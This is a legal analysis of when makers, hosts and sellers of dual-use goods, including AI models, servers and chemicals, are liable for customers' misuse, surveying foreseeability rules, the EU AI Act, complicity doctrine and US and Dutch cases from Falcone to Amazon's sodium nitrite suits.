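The drawback is that "misuse" is a very broad category. If foreseeing misuse in general is enough to establish a duty, foreseeability will rule out hardly any personal injury claims at that stage. Abungu accepts this because juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause. Ramakrishnan is more worried about the cost of litigating that far, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims early. They therefore disagree largely about whether judges or juries should filter out claims. Neither thinks unpredictability is a good defence. Ramakrishnan thinks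 a company may be careless precisely because it releases a model despite a significant risk of harm it can neither predict nor prevent.

Other scholars also favour broad categories. Abungu reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil would have courts ask, under proximate cause, whether the developer could have anticipated the general type of risk. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, takes a similar view of foreseeability and thinks that tort law needs only adjustments for AI. Weil wants a larger change and, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, which carries strict liability. Even under strict liability, courts would still have to decide how broadly to describe the harm, because they generally limit such liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

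### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must evaluate the risks of both proper use and such misuse. Their instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must consider kinds of behaviour without having to predict which customer will misbehave.

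"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing. A manager who lets screening software reject applicants without checking why could be misusing it in this sense. EU machinery law, which predates the AI Act, used the phrase because manufacturers have to expect workers to take shortcuts.

It fits general-purpose tools poorly because it depends on an intended purpose. Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale, reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. Regulators enforce these duties, and a breach would not by itself entitle the hospital's patient to compensation.

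### The reward for not looking

A legal test based on foresight can reward makers for staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan explains that if a company studies its product's dangers, its reports may help people who later sue it to prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Such knowledge can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. Lawyers know this problem from cases about toxic substances. Rane finds it paradoxical that AI developers are the people most able to foresee harmful behaviour by their systems but have the least incentive to do so.

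The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep records that link an attack to a particular account, but if it publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the riskier method of release can therefore expose the company to less legal liability.

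One reply is that courts judge people by what they should have known. This standard works well against the hosting company, which gains no protection by leaving complaints unread, because reading them takes little effort and any jury can see what the company would have learned. A claim against the model's developer is harder. The patient would have to show which tests a reasonable developer would have run and what they would have revealed, and most of the people who could answer those questions work for developers. If no company runs a particular test, the patient can't cite another developer's practice as an example, although courts sometimes find that a whole industry has been careless.

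Even when the patient wins, the company may have saved money by not knowing about the danger. A company that should have known pays compensation, but it may also owe punitive damages if its files show that it did know. The company that didn't know loses that saving only if the jury concludes that it avoided testing on purpose.

Herbosch proposes that the more a developer tells a deployer about an AI agent's limitations, the more of the liability the deployer should bear. This rule would instead give developers a reason to investigate and disclose those limitations. For misuse, it helps only when there is a deployer between the developer and the wrongdoer. In the hospital case, the attacker used the developer's model directly.

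According to Ramakrishnan, replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve the problem either. A strictly liable company pays whenever someone proves that its product caused the harm, so it has even more reason not to collect evidence of causation.

Mandatory testing is the stronger reply, because a company can't gain by skipping a test the law requires. It also works before anyone is hurt. Rane would require developers to test their systems before release and publish the results. Ramakrishnan would give independent experts or officials the legal power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that wrongfully injure someone without having hired independent investigators. California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act partly meet these proposals by requiring large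 developers to disclose their precautions against misuse such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Such rules suit companies with large budgets and products whose dangers show up in testing. The compiler's volunteers could not afford an outside audit, and it would reveal little, since everybody already knows that a compiler will translate harmful code. Tests of a foundation model can reveal which kinds of crime it would help with, but not who will commit them. To find that out, a company has to monitor its customers' accounts or read complaints about them.

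## Knowing that a customer will misuse a tool, and intending it

In the hospital case, nobody at the hosting company had opened the complaint. Suppose instead that an employee opens it, checks the server's records and confirms that the customer is extorting organisations. The company renews the rental anyway because the customer pays on time, and a week later the customer uses the server to attack the hospital. The company now knows what it is helping with, but its only aim is to collect the rent. American judges have disagreed since Prohibition in the 1920s about whether such a supplier is an accomplice.

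### Suspicion, wilful blindness, knowledge and intent

A supplier suspects misuse if it thinks misuse is possible or even likely, and knows of it if it is practically certain that misuse will happen. It intends the misuse if it is trying to bring it about, whether as an end or as a means. One test of intent is whether the supplier's plan would have failed if the customer had given up crime. The host's plan would not have failed, because it would still have collected the rent. It would have failed if the host had been relying on an agreed tenth of the ransom.

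Wilful blindness lies between suspicion and knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a company bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings, copied it, and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this conduct as equivalent to knowledge. Its test requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

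An overworked employee who doesn't get round to reading a complaint is not wilfully blind, but a manager who suspects the customer and tells staff to delete complaints unread probably is. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes some of the legal advantage of not looking, but only for people who already have strong suspicions. A company that never suspected anything can be negligent but not wilfully blind.

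### What an accomplice answers for

If a free choice to commit a crime is a new cause, as Hart and Honoré thought, it is hard to see how a helper could be guilty of that crime. The criminal-law scholar Sanford Kadish answered in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that the law of complicity exists to hold helpers responsible in such cases. An accomplice's guilt is derivative, meaning it depends on the other person's crime. Kadish explained why the law requires intent by comparing an accomplice to someone who appoints an agent. Appointing an agent means agreeing to be bound by what the agent does, and someone who deliberately furthers a crime identifies with it in a similar way.

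The indifferent host has not identified with the attack, so Kadish's comparison favours it. But the comparison also favours a shopkeeper who, caring only about the price, sells a gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his wife, and few people would accept that result.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices do contribute causally to the harm, through what the main wrongdoer does. On his account, the host is responsible for its own wrong of contributing to the attack and doesn't have to inherit the attacker's guilt. This avoids the puzzle about free choice, but the compiler's volunteers also contributed to the attack, so a causal account still needs a separate test of fault to distinguish them from the host.

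Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) starts from the Allied bombing of Dresden. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any of them individually affected how many people died. Kutz holds each airman accountable for intentionally doing his part in what the group did, whatever difference he made. A gang member who negotiates ransoms is therefore not excused by the fact that someone else would have done it. That fact doesn't excuse the host either, but the host has a better defense under this theory, because renting out a server for the usual price is not obviously doing one's part in an extortion.

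Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which draws on the dilemmas of aid workers whose food and medicine also help armed groups. Their account of blame has roughly this form:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntarily the helper acted and what the helper knew or should have known. Badness refers to how bad the main crime is, and contribution depends on factors such as how central the help was. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula is a proposal for how they combine. The host shares no purpose with the attacker, so the second term is zero, but the first is substantial. The compiler's volunteers knew nothing about the attacker, so their responsibility is close to zero, and so are both terms.

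This account seems the most plausible of the four for judging suppliers morally, because it lets us blame the host without treating the host like a member of the gang. Criminal courts have less freedom, because they must find the supplier guilty or not guilty before they can adjust a sentence.

### Sugar, morphine, silver and telephone messages

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) describes the suppliers of about twenty-two illegal stills that operated within fifty miles of Utica, New York, in 1937 and 1938. Joseph Falcone bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months and sold them to three wholesale grocers, who supplied the distillers. Alberico, a partner in one of those groceries, bought over half a million pounds of sugar in three months while the stills were running, but very little after officials raided them. He also sold cans directly to the distillers.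 Someone heard him refuse one distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

A jury convicted Falcone, Alberico and three other suppliers of conspiracy. The appeal court reversed the convictions in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who held that a seller of innocent goods does not become a conspirator just by knowing that the buyer will use them for a crime. The seller must in some sense promote the buyer's venture and "make it his own".

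The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the result in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) on a narrow ground. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and the evidence showed at most that the sellers knew of illegal distilling, not that they knew the distillers had conspired with one another. Prosecutors had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not decide whether they were guilty of that. Lawyers nonetheless often cite *Falcone* as settling that knowledge is not enough.

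The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales sold drugs by mail from Buffalo, and its customers included John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Tate ordered 79,000 half-grain tablets between November 1937 and January 1940, and by the end he was receiving enough for 400 average doses a day.

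The Bureau of Narcotics had also warned Direct Sales in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source, and about 27% of the 204 convicted doctors were its customers, although the country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers. The company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering discounts on lots of 1,000. When Tate put two sizes of tablet on one order form, it sent the larger lot, advised him to reorder the rest separately, and enclosed a red sticker about its discounts.

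The justices distinguished this case from *Falcone* by comparing the goods. They reasoned that anything can serve a crime but some goods are more easily put to illegal use than others, and they contrasted toy pistols and hunting rifles with machine guns. A large order for sugar might come from a bakery, but a large order for morphine from a village doctor has hardly any innocent explanation. The nature of the goods therefore helps to prove what the seller knew.

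The nature of the goods also helps to prove intent, though less directly. Discounts on sugar can attract new lawful customers, but discounts on morphine attract few because a limited number of patients need it, so a seller who promotes it heavily is mostly enlarging the illegal market. Direct Sales also had a stake in Tate's crimes, because it could make the profits it did from him only if he kept breaking the law. The opinion is more lenient towards passive sellers, and a footnote suggests that even continuing to sell to a buyer with a known illegal purpose may not amount to conspiracy if the seller does nothing to encourage the sales.

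The compiler and the cryptography library are closer to sugar than to morphine. Millions of people use them lawfully, and their developers can't tell from a download what a user plans to do. A rented server is similar until a complaint arrives. Once the employee has confirmed the complaint, comparing the server to sugar or morphine adds little, because the host no longer has to guess the customer's purpose from the product.

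Judge Parker took a much stricter view of sellers in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun kept stolen silverware in New York, where it was hard to sell. He sold it to Zucker for $1,400, knowing that Zucker would take it to pawnshops in the South. It was a federal crime to move stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines.

Parker thought that anyone who knowingly supplies the means for a felony is an accomplice, even if they have no stake in it. He argued that someone who gave a criminal the means would clearly be guilty, and that charging for them can't make the supplier innocent. Since a seller can always refuse, Parker reasoned, selling means assenting to the crime. Dutch judges later convicted a trader of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq precursors for chemical weapons, even though his motive was commercial.

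Parker didn't need so broad a rule. He noted that Backun was more than a seller, since he sold to Zucker precisely because Zucker would take the silver south. The court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000.

*Falcone* and *Backun* leave a choice between excusing all indifferent sellers and condemning all those who know of a felony. The California Court of Appeal looked for a middle position in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes. He told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He knew that one of these customers paid for 500 calls a month, and he had used her services himself.

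The judges found that Lauria plainly knew about the prostitution, but held that prosecutors also had to prove he meant to further it. A court could infer that intent if a supplier charged criminals inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did an unusually large share of its business with criminals. None of these applied to Lauria. His prices were standard, and his service had lawful uses, since night-club entertainers and nurses also received calls at odd hours.

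The judges added that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime was serious. Their examples included an answering service that knowingly carried messages for people extorting a ransom, and a petrol seller who knew the buyer was making firebombs. Prostitution was only a misdemeanour, so Lauria was not held liable. The judges left open whether knowledge would be enough for every felony.

The exception for grave crimes is sensible, but it is better explained by the seriousness of the harm than by an inference about intent. A petrol seller is no more likely to want an arson attack than an answering service is to want prostitution, and he may well want it less. But the more serious the harm, the more a supplier should be willing to give up to avoid contributing to it. It would be clearer to say that this is a reason to punish some people who lack intent.

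### Purpose, belief and lesser offences

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which many state legislatures used as a template, largely follows Hand. It requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. An early draft would also have covered anyone who knowingly gave substantial help, but the Institute rejected that provision.

Some states have a separate offence for people who help with a crime without intending it. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation by providing someone with the means or opportunity for a crime while "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one, if the help in fact aids a felony. The offence is usually a misdemeanour, but the penalties rise for aiding the gravest crimes, such as murder.

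Section 45 of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further by making it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime while believing that the crime will be committed and that the act will help. The crime need not happen, so guilt is not derivative in Kadish's sense. Someone who acted reasonably has a defence, and the court can consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the person's purpose. But the maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime itself, so the British offence is a much heavier charge than New York's basic one.

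The rules give different answers about the host that renewed the rental, assuming that a court attributes the employee's knowledge to the company:

| Rule | What the supplier must think or want | The host that renewed the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code | Must want to promote or help the crime | Probably not an accomplice |
| *Backun* | Must know that the buyer will commit a felony | An accomplice |
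| *Lauria* | Must know, and either have a special interest in the crime or know that it is grave | Probably an accomplice, since extorting a ransom was one of the court's examples |
| New York's facilitation offence | Must think it probable that the customer intends a crime | Probably guilty of the lesser offence |
| Serious Crime Act, section 45 | Must believe that the crime will happen and that the act will help | Probably guilty, unless renewing was reasonable |

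### The Supreme Court since 2023

In three recent American civil cases, victims or a government sued companies for aiding somebody else's wrong. The first, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), began after an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms and did too little to stop it.

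All nine justices ruled for the companies. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, they required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the particular attack. ISIS could use the platforms for terrible ends, but criminals can also use telephones and email. The justices saw the complaint as mainly about a failure to act, and worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

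The ruling did not make intent necessary in every case. It allowed strong evidence of either knowledge or assistance to partly make up for weaker evidence of the other, much as Lepora and Goodin combine their factors. According to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023), the justices also left room for claims against a company that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells a terrorist group especially dangerous goods. The host that renewed the rental is in a weaker position than Twitter was, because it had already confirmed what that particular customer was doing.

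Congress can also impose liability for help given without a harmful purpose. In 2010 the Supreme Court read a criminal ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups to cover even help intended for peaceful activities. Transnational Litigation Blog contrasts that broad reading with the narrow one in *Taamneh*.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The 2005 Act that protects the gun industry has an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on gun sales. According to the judgment (reproduced on FindLaw), aiding another person's illegal sale can count. Mexico therefore had to show that the manufacturers had helped dealers sell guns unlawfully.

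The justices unanimously found Mexico's allegations insufficient. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges notes in *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025) that a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that misuse will occur "in some fraction of cases." According to the passage that heads The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a manufacturer is also not an accomplice to every independent retailer that it fails to make obey the law. Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Justice Jackson added that Mexico had not identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law and was objecting to industry practices that legislatures had chosen not to ban.

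This reasoning strongly protects the cryptography library's maintainers, who know only that some users are extortionists. It protects the host less, as *Taamneh* does, and for the same reason. Plaintiffs who relied mainly on a supplier's knowledge also lost in the *Cox* copyright ruling.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a different question in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), although the ruling looks like a further step in the same direction. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, alleged that the American technology company Cisco had helped the Chinese government identify, detain and torture them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

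In June 2026, the justices held by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute. The main reasons in Justice Barrett's majority opinion were that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that only Congress should create rights to sue. The majority also held that the 1991 Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because it applies only to someone who "subjects" another person to torture and does not mention those who help. Justices Kagan and Jackson dissented on the first point but agreed with the result on the second, on which Justice Sotomayor dissented alone.

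Neither holding cleared Cisco of wrongdoing, because the case ended before anyone had proved or disproved the allegations at trial. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco had also asked the justices to decide whether knowledge is enough to make a supplier liable or whether the supplier must share the wrongdoer's purpose. The justices didn't need to answer because they had ruled out the claims altogether.

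In her dissent, Sotomayor set out the allegations, which the justices had to assume were true at that stage. Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build a nationwide surveillance system, the "Golden Shield", so officials invited American companies to design it. Cisco's executives met Chinese leaders and endorsed the campaign against Falun Gong. The company advertised its technology in brochures as useful for that campaign, and called Falun Gong members "viruses" in internal files. Its engineers then built a system that could identify individual believers from their internet use, and kept upgrading it.

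Sotomayor thought this suit posed little danger to foreign policy because Congress and several presidents had already condemned the persecution, and the defendants were an American company and its executives. She also noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises liability for aiding such crimes. She argued that, under the 1991 Act, a company that equips a torture chamber does "subject" the victims to torture in the ordinary sense of the word.

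If the allegations are true, Cisco adapted its product to a purpose it knew and publicly supported, which would probably satisfy even the Model Penal Code's test. Since that would make Cisco more than an indifferent seller of a general-purpose tool, we can learn little from its victory about how much a supplier may know before it becomes blameworthy.

### Whether the indifferent supplier deserves to escape

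The purpose test has an odd consequence when the crime is murder. Under the Model Penal Code, a man who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance on its cargo is a murderer even if he doesn't want the passengers to die, because he is practically certain that they will. Someone who sells him the explosives with the same certainty, but cares only about the price, is not his accomplice under the code. Lord Devlin, an English judge, rejected that kind of distinction in *National Coal Board v. Gamble* (1958), where he said that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he is indifferent to whether the victim lives.

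Defenders of the purpose test can reply that killing is rare, whereas commerce consists of helping people. A grocer who sells food to a known burglar helps him stay fit enough to steal. If knowledge were enough for liability, shops might interrogate customers or turn away anyone with a bad reputation, and juries might decide too readily that a seller must have known. These are serious objections to punishing sellers who only suspect a crime, but they have less force against someone who has already confirmed a particular crime. The grocer's bread also isn't used to commit the crime, unlike the attacker's server.

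It also matters little to the hospital's patient whether the host wanted the attack or was indifferent to it. Intent makes the host worse, since a supplier who wants a crime to succeed may look for ways to help. But an indifferent host has a poor excuse if it could have avoided contributing to a serious crime by declining one month's rent. A lesser offence like New York's suits it better than acquittal or conviction as an extortionist.

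The argument depends on Parker's point that a seller could refuse. Suppose the attacker emails the compiler's volunteers, boasts of using their work and names the next hospital. The volunteers now know as much as the host did, and they should warn the hospital or the police. But they can't take back the copy on the attacker's computer, and withdrawing the compiler from everyone else would not stop the attack. So continuing to publish it would not show indifference to the patients.

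## Makers and sellers of dual-use chemicals

The sugar wholesalers and the morphine company faced criminal charges. Makers of other dangerous chemicals have more often faced civil suits from people seeking compensation for bombings, deaths or the costs of the drug trade. For decades American judges dismissed the best-known of these suits before a jury heard any evidence. In 2026, however, two courts allowed families to sue Amazon over a chemical it had sold to people who killed themselves. Most of the allegations about what these companies knew have not been tested at trial.

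### Fertiliser and two bombings

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. They had made the bomb partly from fertiliser. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued three companies that had allegedly made or sold the ingredients, arguing that they should have made their products harder to detonate.

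In the Third Circuit case *Port Authority of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Port Authority made several allegations to show that precautions were available. An inventor had patented a cheap additive for one of the fertilisers in 1968, and from 1985 anyone could use the process without a licence. Several European governments had restricted such fertilisers or required safety tests. Some American states had considered requiring additives after protesters bombed a University of Wisconsin building, but manufacturers had resisted and the proposals failed.

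The appeal judges still upheld the dismissal of the suit. They reasoned that the fertiliser was not explosive until the terrorists altered it, and that the maker of a safe raw material has no duty to stop a buyer from making it dangerous. They also said that manufacturers need not prevent a crime "entirely foreign" to a product's purpose, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the bombing, and that the terrorists' own acts broke the chain of causation.

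The argument about raw materials is sensible, since a steel mill can't supervise everything its customers build, but the argument about foreseeability is weaker. The trial judge had described the history as one accident fifty years earlier, one American attack almost thirty years earlier and scattered incidents abroad. But the incidents abroad had persuaded several governments to regulate fertiliser, which suggests that another bomb was more than a remote possibility. The judge had also said during argument that he couldn't believe a jury would deny the Port Authority damages.

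The decision is easier to defend as a judgment about fairness, which the appeal judges called the real test under New Jersey law. They also cited a New York case in which someone had put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. The manufacturer was not liable, even though the same thing had happened four years earlier. On that view, a manufacturer can foresee a crime quite clearly and still have no duty to design its product against it.

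A fertiliser bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995 and killed 168 people. Victims sued the manufacturer ICI Explosives. Under Oklahoma law, a later act relieves an earlier party of liability if it was independent of what that party did, was enough by itself to cause the injury, and was not reasonably foreseeable. Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.*, held that the bombing met all three conditions.

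Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen terrorists using its product in a bomb somewhere in the United States, but he thought this too general. One of the bombers had allegedly used a false name to buy the fertiliser from a farmers' cooperative in McPherson, Kansas, whose customers were typically farmers. Russell wrote that ICI would have had more reason to expect a bombing if it had labelled the product explosive-grade and sold it in New York or Washington.

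This reasoning is strange, because the victims complained that ICI had sold an explosive-grade product under a fertiliser label, and Russell counted that label in ICI's favour. He had a better argument from the regulations. Congress had left the unmixed chemical out of the explosives law it passed in 1970, and federal rules exempted fertiliser sellers from licensing and record-keeping. Nobody had required ICI to find out who its final customers were.

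The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc.* in 1998. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, the product-liability claim failed partly because the fertiliser was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer. That test suits claims by users, such as a farmer hurt while spreading fertiliser, but offers very little to an office worker who never bought any.

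### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

The fertiliser companies could argue that bombings were rare, but the misuse of cold medicines was routine when twenty Arkansas counties sued Pfizer and other manufacturers. The medicines contained ingredients that illegal laboratories needed to make methamphetamine. The counties wanted to recover what they had spent on policing, jails, addiction treatment and care for the children of people arrested.

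*Ashley County v. Pfizer, Inc.* (Hansen, 2009) describes allegations that the companies had known about the misuse since at least 1986 and that federal drug officials had sent some of them warning letters. The companies could have asked shops to keep the medicine behind the counter, limit quantities and make buyers sign for it, but instead they fought attempts to regulate sales. After federal rules imposed such limits in 2005, one company's revenue fell from $182 million to $30 million.

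The counties took that drop as proof that the companies had been selling far more than patients needed. It is some evidence of that, but it doesn't show that criminals had been buying five-sixths of the medicine, because some people with colds will switch to another product if they have to queue and sign a register.

Hansen upheld the dismissal of the counties' suit, even assuming that the manufacturers knew drug producers were buying their products. Independent shops, drug producers and drug distributors all stood between the manufacturers and the counties' costs. The manufacturers had broken no rule in a heavily regulated trade, and only the shops could take the precautions the counties wanted. Hansen also feared many similar suits, perhaps beginning with one against farmers' cooperatives for not telling their customers to guard another of the drug's ingredients against theft.

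The counties had also claimed that the companies were unjustly enriched. Hansen rejected this claim because, when they provided police and treatment services, the counties had not expected drug companies to pay for them.

The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, compared the ruling with a Georgia case against South Asian shop owners and found nearly identical facts but an entirely different outcome. One difference is that a shopkeeper sees the customer and can refuse a suspicious sale. This only partly justifies treating shopkeepers more harshly, because a manufacturer that receives official warnings and national sales figures may know much more about the misuse than a small-town shopkeeper.

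### Amazon and sodium nitrite

Amazon, unlike the drug companies, sold directly to people who misused the product to harm themselves. Halverson (2026), in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon 'suicide kits' can proceed*, counts at least ten lawsuits since 2022 over Amazon's sales of concentrated sodium nitrite, a chemical used in laboratories and meat preservation. The Washington Supreme Court's *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) concerned four people aged 17 to 27 who died by suicide in 2020 and 2021.

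Their families allege that the concentrated product has no household use and that parents had been telling Amazon about such deaths since 2018. Two other online marketplaces stopped selling it in 2019 and 2020, and one supplier did the same after federal regulators warned it in 2021. Amazon allegedly kept selling other brands and removed reviews in which grieving relatives described the danger. Its recommendation software also allegedly showed buyers other products that would assist a suicide.

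A lower appeal court had dismissed the claims, relying on a 1930 case about a man who killed himself after a taxi injured him. Under that case, a voluntary suicide generally broke the chain of causation, much as a free choice does in Hart and Honoré's formula. In February 2026, all nine justices of the state's highest court disagreed. The majority held that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care and that a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of the sales. It drew on an earlier ruling against a hospital that had known a patient was at risk.

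Bexis (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and medical-device companies, objects that the hospital knew the individual patient, whereas Amazon was selling to strangers on the internet, and that the result is a duty owed to the entire world. The difference is real, but if the product had no household use, Amazon could have sold it only to laboratories and food businesses, which would have protected customers it couldn't identify. The fertiliser companies could not have turned away private buyers without turning away farmers.

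In *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, also argues for liability on the grounds that Amazon collects so much data on its customers that it can foresee how they will use products. The families' case doesn't depend on this argument, which would matter more for a product with many household uses, where a seller would need some way to tell dangerous buyers from harmless ones.

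Amazon also asked how many reports of misuse a shop must receive before it has to stop selling a product. The majority gave no number because it was deciding only whether the suits could proceed. The question will come up again at trial, and it is a fair one for any seller of common goods that a few people use to harm themselves.

Two separate opinions went further. In one, the judge rejected the idea that algorithms are neutral and saw no difference between recommending these products together online and putting them together on a shelf. The judge thought a jury could find that Amazon acted recklessly or even intentionally if the families prove their allegations. In the other, the judge argued that someone who chooses death under overwhelming pain does not choose voluntarily in the legal sense. Neither argument would have helped the bombing victims, because the fertiliser companies did not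 promote anything for use in bombs and the bombers were not acting under overwhelming pain.

In the latest appellate ruling, on 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) revived a related federal suit, *McCarthy v. Amazon*. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Must Litigate Case Over Teen Suicide Substance Sales* (2026) explains that the judges rejected Amazon's argument that a seller can be liable under Washington's statute only if the product is defective. A seller in Washington can be negligent in how it sells a product that works as it should. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and neither court has found Amazon at fault. VCPost's *Amazon Accused of Failing to Prevent Harm From Sodium Nitrite Sales* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the chemical, "like many products", can be misused. Amazon has since limited the concentration that sellers may offer on its site.

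### Two suppliers of Iraq's mustard gas

In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population with mustard gas. One ingredient was thiodiglycol, which manufacturers also use in inks and textile dyes. The American company Alcolac made it, and the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold it to Iraq.

*Aziz v. Alcolac, Incorporated* (Diaz, 2011) summarises a complaint alleging that Alcolac had known since 1982 that its product could be used to make mustard gas. According to the complaint, Alcolac delivered more than a million pounds of the chemical to NuKraft, a new customer in Brooklyn, in late 1987 and early 1988. Alcolac allegedly knew that NuKraft was a shell company, set up to send the chemical to Europe and then elsewhere through a Swiss firm. The shipments reached Iraq, which made them into mustard gas and used it to attack the Kurds.

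Kurdish victims and relatives of the dead sued under the two statutes that later featured in *Cisco*. The judges held that the torture statute covered only human beings, not companies. Under the Alien Tort Statute, they required proof that Alcolac had acted with the purpose of facilitating the attacks. The victims had asserted this purpose in a single sentence without supporting facts, so they lost. Two months earlier, another federal appeals court had accepted knowledge as enough, relying on the war-crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Judge Diaz preferred the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, because more than a hundred countries had ratified it. Bellinger (2011), in *Another ATS Decision*, called the ruling cautious. *Cisco* has since closed this route to compensation.

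Van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and his sentence after two appeals was sixteen and a half years. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew Iraq's leaders intended genocide. A Dutch civil court later ordered him to compensate some of the victims.

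The legal test explains much of the difference. In Dutch criminal law a person can intend a result by knowingly accepting a considerable chance of it, so van Anraat's commercial motive was no defence, though it might have been under Diaz's rule. Even if the Kurdish victims had proved that Alcolac knew exactly where its product was going, they would still have had to show that the company wanted to help.

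The Dutch prosecutors also had far better evidence. After investigating for years, they had a business partner's testimony and signs that van Anraat had disguised shipments. The Kurdish victims lost before they could demand Alcolac's internal papers. Purpose is particularly hard to prove at that stage because the documents that might reveal it are in the defendant's files.

Van Anraat was also closer to the user, because he dealt directly with Iraqi buyers while Alcolac sold to an intermediary. American investigators believed that van Anraat was behind the Brooklyn orders, in which case he and Alcolac were part of the same supply chain. But distance from the user shouldn't excuse a manufacturer that knows its customer is a shell company. The shops in the Arkansas case were real businesses with ordinary customers, whereas a shell company that hides the final buyer is itself a warning sign.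 On the facts alleged, Alcolac was less culpable than van Anraat and considerably more culpable than the fertiliser companies.

### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Alcolac did plead guilty in 1989 to breaking export law over another sale. In 1987 it had filled a German company's order for 120 tons, about ten times larger than any previous order, although American officials had warned it about export restrictions. The shipment ended up in Iran. Prosecutors did not need to show that Alcolac wanted anyone gassed, because the offence was the export itself.

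The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Ink manufacturers can therefore buy thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The quantity condition matters because inspectors can measure a stockpile more easily than they can determine what its owner intends.

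Inspectors also need to know which factories to visit, so the Convention sorts particular chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use:

| Schedule | What it lists | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical or protective purposes |
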